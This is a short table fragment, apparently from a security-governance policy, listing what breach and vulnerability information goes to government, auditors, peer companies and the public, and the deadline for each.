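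| Government | Serious breaches and weaknesses that many organizations share | The cause, the repair and any practice that failed | Five days after discovery of a serious breach; 30 days for a widely shared weakness |
| Auditors and embedded assessors | Every open finding, read on the company's premises | Evidence that the repair works, with a chance to test it | Three months after discovery |
| Peer companies | The kind of weakness and any temporary protection, without the names of exposed systems | Technical details and which repairs worked | Seven days after discovery if attackers are using it; otherwise 30 days after repair or six months after discovery, whichever comes first |
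| Public | The number and age of serious open findings; a warning if people need to act | What failed, for how long, and who checked the repair | 30 days after repair; if the weakness is still open after a year, a notice that it exists and why the repair is late |
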